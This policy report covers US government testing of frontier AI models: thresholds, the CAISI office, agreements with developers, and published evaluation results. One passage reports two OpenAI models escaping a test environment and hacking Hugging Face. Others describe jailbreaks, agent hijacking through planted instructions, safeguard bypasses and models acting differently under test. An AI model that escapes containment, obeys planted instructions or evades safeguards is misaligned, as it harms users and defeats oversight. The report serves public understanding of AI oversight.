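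Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold, even if the model inherits much of the larger one's skill at hacking. That model could still meet Biden's written definition, but a version with 8 billion parameters could not, however dangerous it was, because the definition required tens of billions. The 2026 benchmark handles this case better because it applies regardless of size. But a distilled model that is good at hacking, though somewhat worse than the best models, might not count as state-of-the-art.

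Chinese open-weight models are a practical problem for both rules. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model matched or beat Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Biden's reporting duty was of little use against a company in China. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, with 10²⁶ operations as part of the interim test, but a Chinese developer using its own computers would have avoided those rules too.

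The 2026 framework depends on cooperation before release, which a Chinese company has little reason to offer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which is Alibaba's model. Government testers can download such models once they are public, but so can attackers. In November the administration had not restricted Chinese models, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that it was considering making American companies disclose their use of them.

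The computing threshold is clear but rather arbitrary when applied to modest upgrades. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ more, the new version crosses the threshold even if it is barely better. Under Trump's order, whether an upgrade is covered depends on whose reading is right. If the order sets a fixed threshold of hacking ability, every successor to a covered model would normally be covered too. Sacks's reading, under which only a step-change counts, would exclude most successors, so a developer could make a large advance through a series of small releases without any of them being covered.

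Officials have since taken a broader view than Sacks. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for "every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The official did not say that the NSA had found that any of the three was a covered frontier model, so the government may be reviewing models that do not meet its own definition.

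A developer may also keep a powerful model for its own use. Biden's reporting duty applied to training, including planned training, whether or not the company ever sold the model. Trump's order sets the period of government access by counting back from the planned date of release to trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model early. A model kept inside the company has no such date. At the August briefing, officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, so the government is less likely to see an internal model early.

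In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October address this danger without a threshold for computing power or cyber capability. They call for a risk assessment before a training run begins, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but leave it to the company.

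## The federal testing office and its agreements with developers

To test a model, officials need people with the skills to do it and a developer willing to provide the model. For unclassified testing, they rely on a small office inside NIST. The office has had three names since 2023 and had three leaders between April and July 2026. It works with developers by agreement and has no power to approve a model or block its release.

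### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, while she and Vice President Kamala Harris were at an AI safety summit in Britain. The Commerce Department (2023) said the institute would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide testing environments for researchers, and work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's.

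Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Biden wanted the institute to support the department's work under his executive order. The institute stayed open after Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but it lost its original assignment.

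Kelly left the next month, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, which also mentions layoffs affecting 73 people at NIST. NIST is much larger than the institute, so that number does not show how many people the institute lost.

Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The criticism was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

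Lutnick kept the office inside NIST, with voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations still its main work. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that favours dangers testers can already measure over more speculative ones, such as a future model escaping human control.

He also gave CAISI the task of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The plan in 2023 had been for the institute to align its work with that of foreign institutes. The new task could conflict with CAISI's work of looking for dangers in American companies' models if it found a serious flaw that would help a foreign government argue for stricter rules.

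The third name, CAISSI, followed Trump's instruction of 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence". By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the term. The office's list of tasks barely changed, apart from "SI" replacing "AI".

### Leadership since April 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him on his fourth day, and people attributed the decision partly to its hostility towards Anthropic.

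If the second account is right, the decision could make it harder to find good testers. Because only a few companies train frontier models, many of the people who understand them best have worked for one, and an office that rejects candidates because of a former employer has fewer experts to choose from. But an official who recently worked for a developer may favour it or its rivals, which is a fair reason for rules on conflicts of interest.

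Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary.

Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, then became acting director of CAISI. He had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and now held both jobs. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

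### How a testing agreement works

The 2024 agreements were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. If so, a developer could stop supplying models without breaking the law, though it would risk annoying the government.

Testing normally begins when a developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. CAISI's staff run the evaluations, sometimes with specialists from other agencies, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI then gives the developer feedback.

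The developer can respond to that feedback by strengthening its safeguards, delaying the release or changing nothing. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can also test a model after release and carry out research with the developer.

CAISI's findings help other officials understand what the models can do, but neither the developer nor anyone in the government has to act on them. A bad result can matter only if the developer, or an official with some other legal power over the company, chooses to act on it.

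NIST announced the May 2026 agreements without describing any confidentiality terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer can stop CAISI from publishing a finding, how long the government may keep access to a model, or whether another agency may use the results against the developer.

That last uncertainty became important in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, according to Transformer, although its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. A developer might still hesitate to give a model with weakened safeguards to an office whose parent department can restrict its sales.

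### The three rounds of agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute "early access to major new AI models", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). The institute would have access before and after release. *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American technical standards, adds that the institute and the companies would study how to evaluate and reduce risks.

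NIST disclosed in May 2026 that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed, but the titles of its two announcements suggest a change in emphasis. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* was about safety research, testing and evaluation, while the 2026 title refers to "national security testing". The basic arrangement of access before and after release remained, and both companies stayed although they could have left.

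The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with CAISI agreements to five. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total appears to include tests done after release, so it does not mean that CAISI tested 40 models before release.

The evaluations of unreleased models show that developers sometimes let the government test a model before it goes on sale, and perhaps one that they will only use themselves. NIST did not say whether the agreements require such testing or leave the choice to the developer.

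Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. The testing continued, however, according to two sources who told Transformer in July that CAISI was still working on frontier models.

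Meta was not part of the May announcement, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, and there is no sign that it has joined since. On 5 December 2026, NIST's AI news list included no later agreement with Meta or any other developer, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the May agreements.

CAISI has also signed agreements that do not provide early access to frontier models. One with the nonprofit OpenMined is for joint research. Another with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, supports evaluations of AI that federal agencies may buy.

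### Help from other agencies

Much of the expertise needed to test a model for weapons knowledge is outside the Commerce Department, so in November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It helped carry out the memorandum on AI and national security that Biden had signed the previous month.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

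- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute chaired the group. Members agreed to contribute specialists and equipment, develop new evaluations and attack models together in red-team exercises. The subjects ranged from nuclear, chemical and biological security to cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A biologist from the National Institutes of Health could answer questions that a software engineer at CAISI probably could not, such as whether a model's advice about a virus would work.

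TRAINS continued under Trump and grew. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and they regularly gave CAISI feedback on its evaluations. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small office, access to experts it could not afford to hire. But these experts work for other agencies, which can recall them for more urgent work.

### Money and staff compared with Britain's

CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It also has no regulatory powers, and it tests models from the same American companies, so the two offices are fairly easy to compare.

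| Budget | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Roll Call |
| CAISI's funding in 2026 including a loan | About $15 million | Transformer |
| Annual funding for CAISI in a House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Roll Call |
| Annual funding in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew | $100 million | Roll Call |
| British institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | Calculated from Associated Press and Transformer |

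The first figure comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The second adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because CAISI is spreading the loan over two years. The British range is an estimate based on two press comparisons. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if the comparison includes the loan.

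Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and suggests that this affects the results. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI's published documents on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The comparison is only suggestive, because companies choose what to publish and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

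The budget figures probably exaggerate the difference in capacity, because they leave out the time and equipment that other agencies contribute through TRAINS. CAISI also has some very experienced people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But borrowed specialists can't make up for a shortage of permanent staff when several companies release models in the same month and each wants an answer before its launch date.

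Members of Congress from both parties want to give the office more money and a basis in law. In February 2026, four senators introduced a bill to provide that legal basis, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill in June. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

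The House bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members have discussed putting it in a different department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth. Moving to Energy would bring CAISI closer to scientists who understand nuclear weapons and to large government computers. The move could also disrupt the relations the office has built with developers since 2024.

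### CAISI after the June 2026 order

According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump's June order gave the NSA the central role in the new system and left NIST with only a right to be consulted.

However, the order took little existing work away from CAISI. Biden had assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA in 2024, and CAISI kept its agreements and its unclassified evaluations. The new system may also need CAISI's staff. CISA shares responsibility for the classified tests, but the administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In October, Reuters reported that CAISI still had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

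In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, which a secret report could not do.

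In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, raised concerns about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The AI Action Plan had assigned that subject to CAISI.

CAISI still published some work during the pause. In July it and the British institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, and CAISI was still issuing draft guidance in late November. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it wrote that month that the office "has stopped publishing its research". But the public cannot know how many finished assessments CAISI has withheld.

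The White House has taken more direct control. The administration planned to move three CAISI officials there in October, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters, citing The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

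Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money. The second argument has some merit, because good evaluations are of little use if decision-makers ignore them, as they apparently did in June.

The critics' concern is more serious, though, because no law guarantees CAISI's existence or its right to publish, and if Transformer's account of Burns's removal is correct, the White House could already choose its director. The new arrangement also depends on officials who may not stay long. In November Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as Cairncross's acting replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

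## What the government's tests measure and what they found

CAISI has published only a small part of its work, but its reports explain the tests well enough for an outsider to follow. It measures a model's capabilities, such as whether it can break into a computer, and the safeguards that should stop it from doing so for a criminal, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How a capability test works

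Testers begin with a threat, such as a criminal breaking into a company's network, and work out which skills it requires. Then they write or borrow tasks that need those skills. The clearest public examples are in two technical reports from late 2024, which the American and British institutes wrote together under the names US AISI and UK AISI.

Many of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges. The testers hide a string of random characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to get past the system's security to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. In their report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described 40 such challenges from a public collection called Cybench. In the original competitions, the first human team to solve a challenge took from two minutes for the easiest to 1,494 minutes, or about 25 hours, for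 the hardest.

The British testers had 47 challenges of their own, 32 of them private. A model may have seen a public challenge and its solution during training, so private challenges measure its ability more accurately. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. An "apprentice", for example, has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

The testers run the model as an agent, using software that works in a loop:

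1. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model replies with a command.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model finds the flag or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and a program for taking apart other software. Before the full test, staff tried the setup on separate practice tasks, read the results and corrected faults in the instructions or equipment, so that a model would not fail because of the testers' mistakes.

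A model's answers vary between attempts, so the US testers ran each Cybench challenge ten times. o1's average success rate on a single attempt, called Pass@1, was 34.5 percent. It solved 45 percent of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. Pass@10 is the better guide to what an attacker with unlimited tries could do, while Pass@1 is more useful if one failed attempt would alert the victim.

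With only 40 challenges, much depends on which ones the testers happened to choose. They expressed this uncertainty as a standard error. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, where *p* is the share solved and *N* the number of tasks, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ (N − 1))

For o1, this gives √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08, so its score was 45 percent, give or take 8 points. The best of the other models scored 35 percent, give or take 7.6 points, so the two ranges overlap. But all the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three more, so its lead is more convincing than it looks from the ranges alone.

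The last step is to compare the new model with those already on sale, to see whether its release would give attackers something they don't have, and with people, to see how much skill it could replace.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Testers prefer to run capability tests on models with weakened safeguards because refusals count as failures, so scores can understate what a model could do if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

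CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with several American ones. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their developers' filters. These versions were still trained to refuse some requests, so CAISI's scores may still be somewhat low.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned the filters back on to test the American models as the public gets them. In one test, it sent each model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. It then repeated them using a jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

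Unprotected versions also help in safeguard tests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. This saves time, which matters when a release date is close.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

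The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024. They published the findings four weeks later, on 19 November. They also tested o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before that model's release on 5 December, then published the report 13 days later.

The table gives the main scores from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the other models in the same report, including older models from the same developer.

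| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third test, a score of 0 meant the model had made no improvement and 100 meant it had matched the best human improvement.

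Neither model was far ahead of those already available, and both were weak at hacking by later standards. None of the five models in the o1 report solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes.

Small differences in these scores mean little. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the subject of one report and a comparison model in the other. Its score on apprentice-level challenges was 36 percent in November and 46 percent in December. The British testers counted 14 challenges at that level in November and 13 in December, so each challenge was worth about seven points.

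The o1 model's poor results in software engineering may also reflect faults in the early version that OpenAI supplied. That version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to build workarounds. The British institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

The American institute asked Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, such as how to correct a laboratory procedure. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared its answers with those of experts with doctoral-level training. Claude did worse than the experts on laboratory procedures, planning the copying of DNA and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as the experts on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had suitable software. The American institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and the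 British one did not publish its biology results.

The clearest warning was about safeguards. When US testers tried publicly available jailbreaks on Claude, in most cases it gave answers it should have refused. British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness, and that Anthropic might have other protections outside the model. The institutes did not publish a safeguard test of o1.

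Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests of o1 by reading records of the model's actions and judging how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The tests had no passing score, and both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. A developer could therefore say the government had tested its model, but not that the government had approved it.

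In the same months, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and 14 languages. They did this mainly to practise working together and knew that some of the tests were too easy to reveal much.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

From September 2025 on, most of CAISI's published evaluations were of Chinese models, which it could download and test without an agreement with their developers.

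CAISI began by comparing three DeepSeek models with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models by a government agency. The summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

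- The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and hacking, where the gap was widest.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
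- Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to fall for hijacking.
- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often.

CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or website, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Unlike a jailbreak, which mainly endangers other people, hijacking endangers the person using the agent.

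In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It solved 40 percent of the Cybench cybersecurity challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. It agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

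By 2026, CAISI was combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It borrowed the method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI scores ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

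CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap appeared to be about two months. The estimates differed because they relied on different tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

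CAISI has the better case because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the private ones. But the "eight months" figure is an average over tasks that one agency chose, and nobody outside the agency can repeat the tests on the private benchmarks.

The gap was smaller for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded.

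Safeguard scores matter less for open-weight models like GLM-5.2 because anyone who runs one can remove its refusal training. CAISI says its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

Two weeks later, CAISI and the British institute published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), days before the company planned to release the model's weights. The models tested had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

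| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The tests of 2024 and 2026 differ too much for an exact comparison, but they show clear progress. In under two years, the best models went from failing challenges that took a human team an hour and a half to completing a 20-hour attack in more than half of their attempts.

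The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

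### Was the DeepSeek report trade policy?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called NIST's 2025 DeepSeek report a "political hit piece" and industrial policy meant to protect American companies. He argued that the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own machine, which need not send data anywhere. He also objected that outsiders could not check CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias or included other open models such as Llama and Mistral.

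The way officials presented the report supports his suspicion. Lutnick announced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios. The AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to conduct such evaluations.

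Hartford is also right about political bias. CAISI also asked American models its questions about Communist Party narratives, but those questions don't test whether the models favour American views. NIST did not claim in its summary that DeepSeek's models contained spyware, though some alarmed readers apparently believed it had.

His other objections are weaker. CAISI did include an open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though a wider selection would have better shown whether poor safeguards were a problem with DeepSeek or with open models generally. Private benchmarks are hard to check, but if all of a test's questions are public, developers can raise their scores by training on the answers. A company that uses DeepSeek's model as an agent needs to know about hijacking even if it runs the model on its own computers. Hartford himself advises developers to test any model for such weaknesses.

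CAISI's later reports are the best evidence against the charge that it only wanted to make Chinese products look bad, because they include several findings that favor those products. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its earlier result on cost. It praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

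Policy probably influenced which models CAISI wrote about more than it influenced their scores. Even supporters value the reports partly for competitive reasons. In the letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, Budd (2026) praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models as part of the fight for American leadership in AI.

### Flaws that developers fixed

The strongest evidence that government testing makes products safer comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Both describe flaws that government testers found and the companies then fixed.

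OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but with more work it showed that an attack could succeed about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

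The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses between May and August 2025. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. The testers thought the safeguards were much stronger by the end of the testing.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one led it to restructure its safeguards so that similar attacks would fail too.

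These accounts come from companies that chose what to disclose and benefit from looking responsible, but the governments' accounts agree with them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, done with UK AISI. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* said the work had depended on deep access, including to private tools and details of the safeguards. CAISI's share of the credit is less clear, because OpenAI attributes the work on biology to UK AISI and Anthropic does not say which institute found which flaw.

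The work also differed from the tests of 2024. It lasted for months, with meetings about once a week with OpenAI and daily contact with Anthropic during critical periods. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and also attacked the product after its release. A short test before release might not have found the same flaws.

Testers with this much help can find weaknesses that an ordinary criminal would miss. For example, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the British testers could keep trying. Some of the flaws were therefore less urgent than they might seem, but finding them early gave the company time to act.

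### What the published results leave out

On 5 May 2026, NIST said CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations. By then, only five of the reports on individual models described above had appeared, or six with the Llama exercise. The proportion published is uncertain because NIST did not say how it counts evaluations, and the first DeepSeek report alone covered three models. It is reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the published evaluations are typical of the rest.

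The last of these reports devoted to a commercial American model is the o1 report of December 2024. Since then, the government's public scores for American models have come mainly from reports on their Chinese rivals. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for instance, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on the test of attacks on Chrome's software, while the Chinese model scored 21.4. The assessment does not measure how well Mythos Preview's safeguards would stop a criminal from using that ability, because CAISI used other American models for the safeguard tests.

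In 2024 the institutes had limited time with the models and warned that users would probably find better ways to use them and defeat their safeguards. The institutes also spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost. A determined attacker could pay for more attempts or build better tools around the model, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the models can do.

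A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. One of the British prompts asked the model to find a flag hidden at a certain address, a request that a real criminal wouldn't make. A model that held back would seem less capable than it is, and one that behaved especially well would seem to have stronger safeguards than it does. Experts who read test records may notice a model refusing or giving up early, but they can't always tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task. More realistic tasks would help, though they take longer to build.

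Even an accurate score does not measure uplift. A model that answers biology questions as well as an expert might help a novice who has never worked in a laboratory a great deal or very little. In 2024 the American institute suggested measuring this by giving people practical laboratory tasks to do with AI assistance.

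## The 2023 duty to report test results, and its end

CAISI depends on developers to let it test their models before release. Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 legally required some developers to tell the government about their own tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. No other president has placed a general duty on frontier developers.

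### What companies had to report

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. According to the order's text on govinfo, the government's document service, a company had to report if it was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Its reports had to cover:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
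- who owned and held the models' weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Computation thresholds determined which models and clusters the duty covered.

A duty to report test results is weaker than a duty to test. At first, companies had to report only the results of tests they had "conducted" on the dangers in Biden's interim list, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that danger to report. Once NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, the reports were to cover tests based on it. This wording implied that companies would run those tests but did not require them to.

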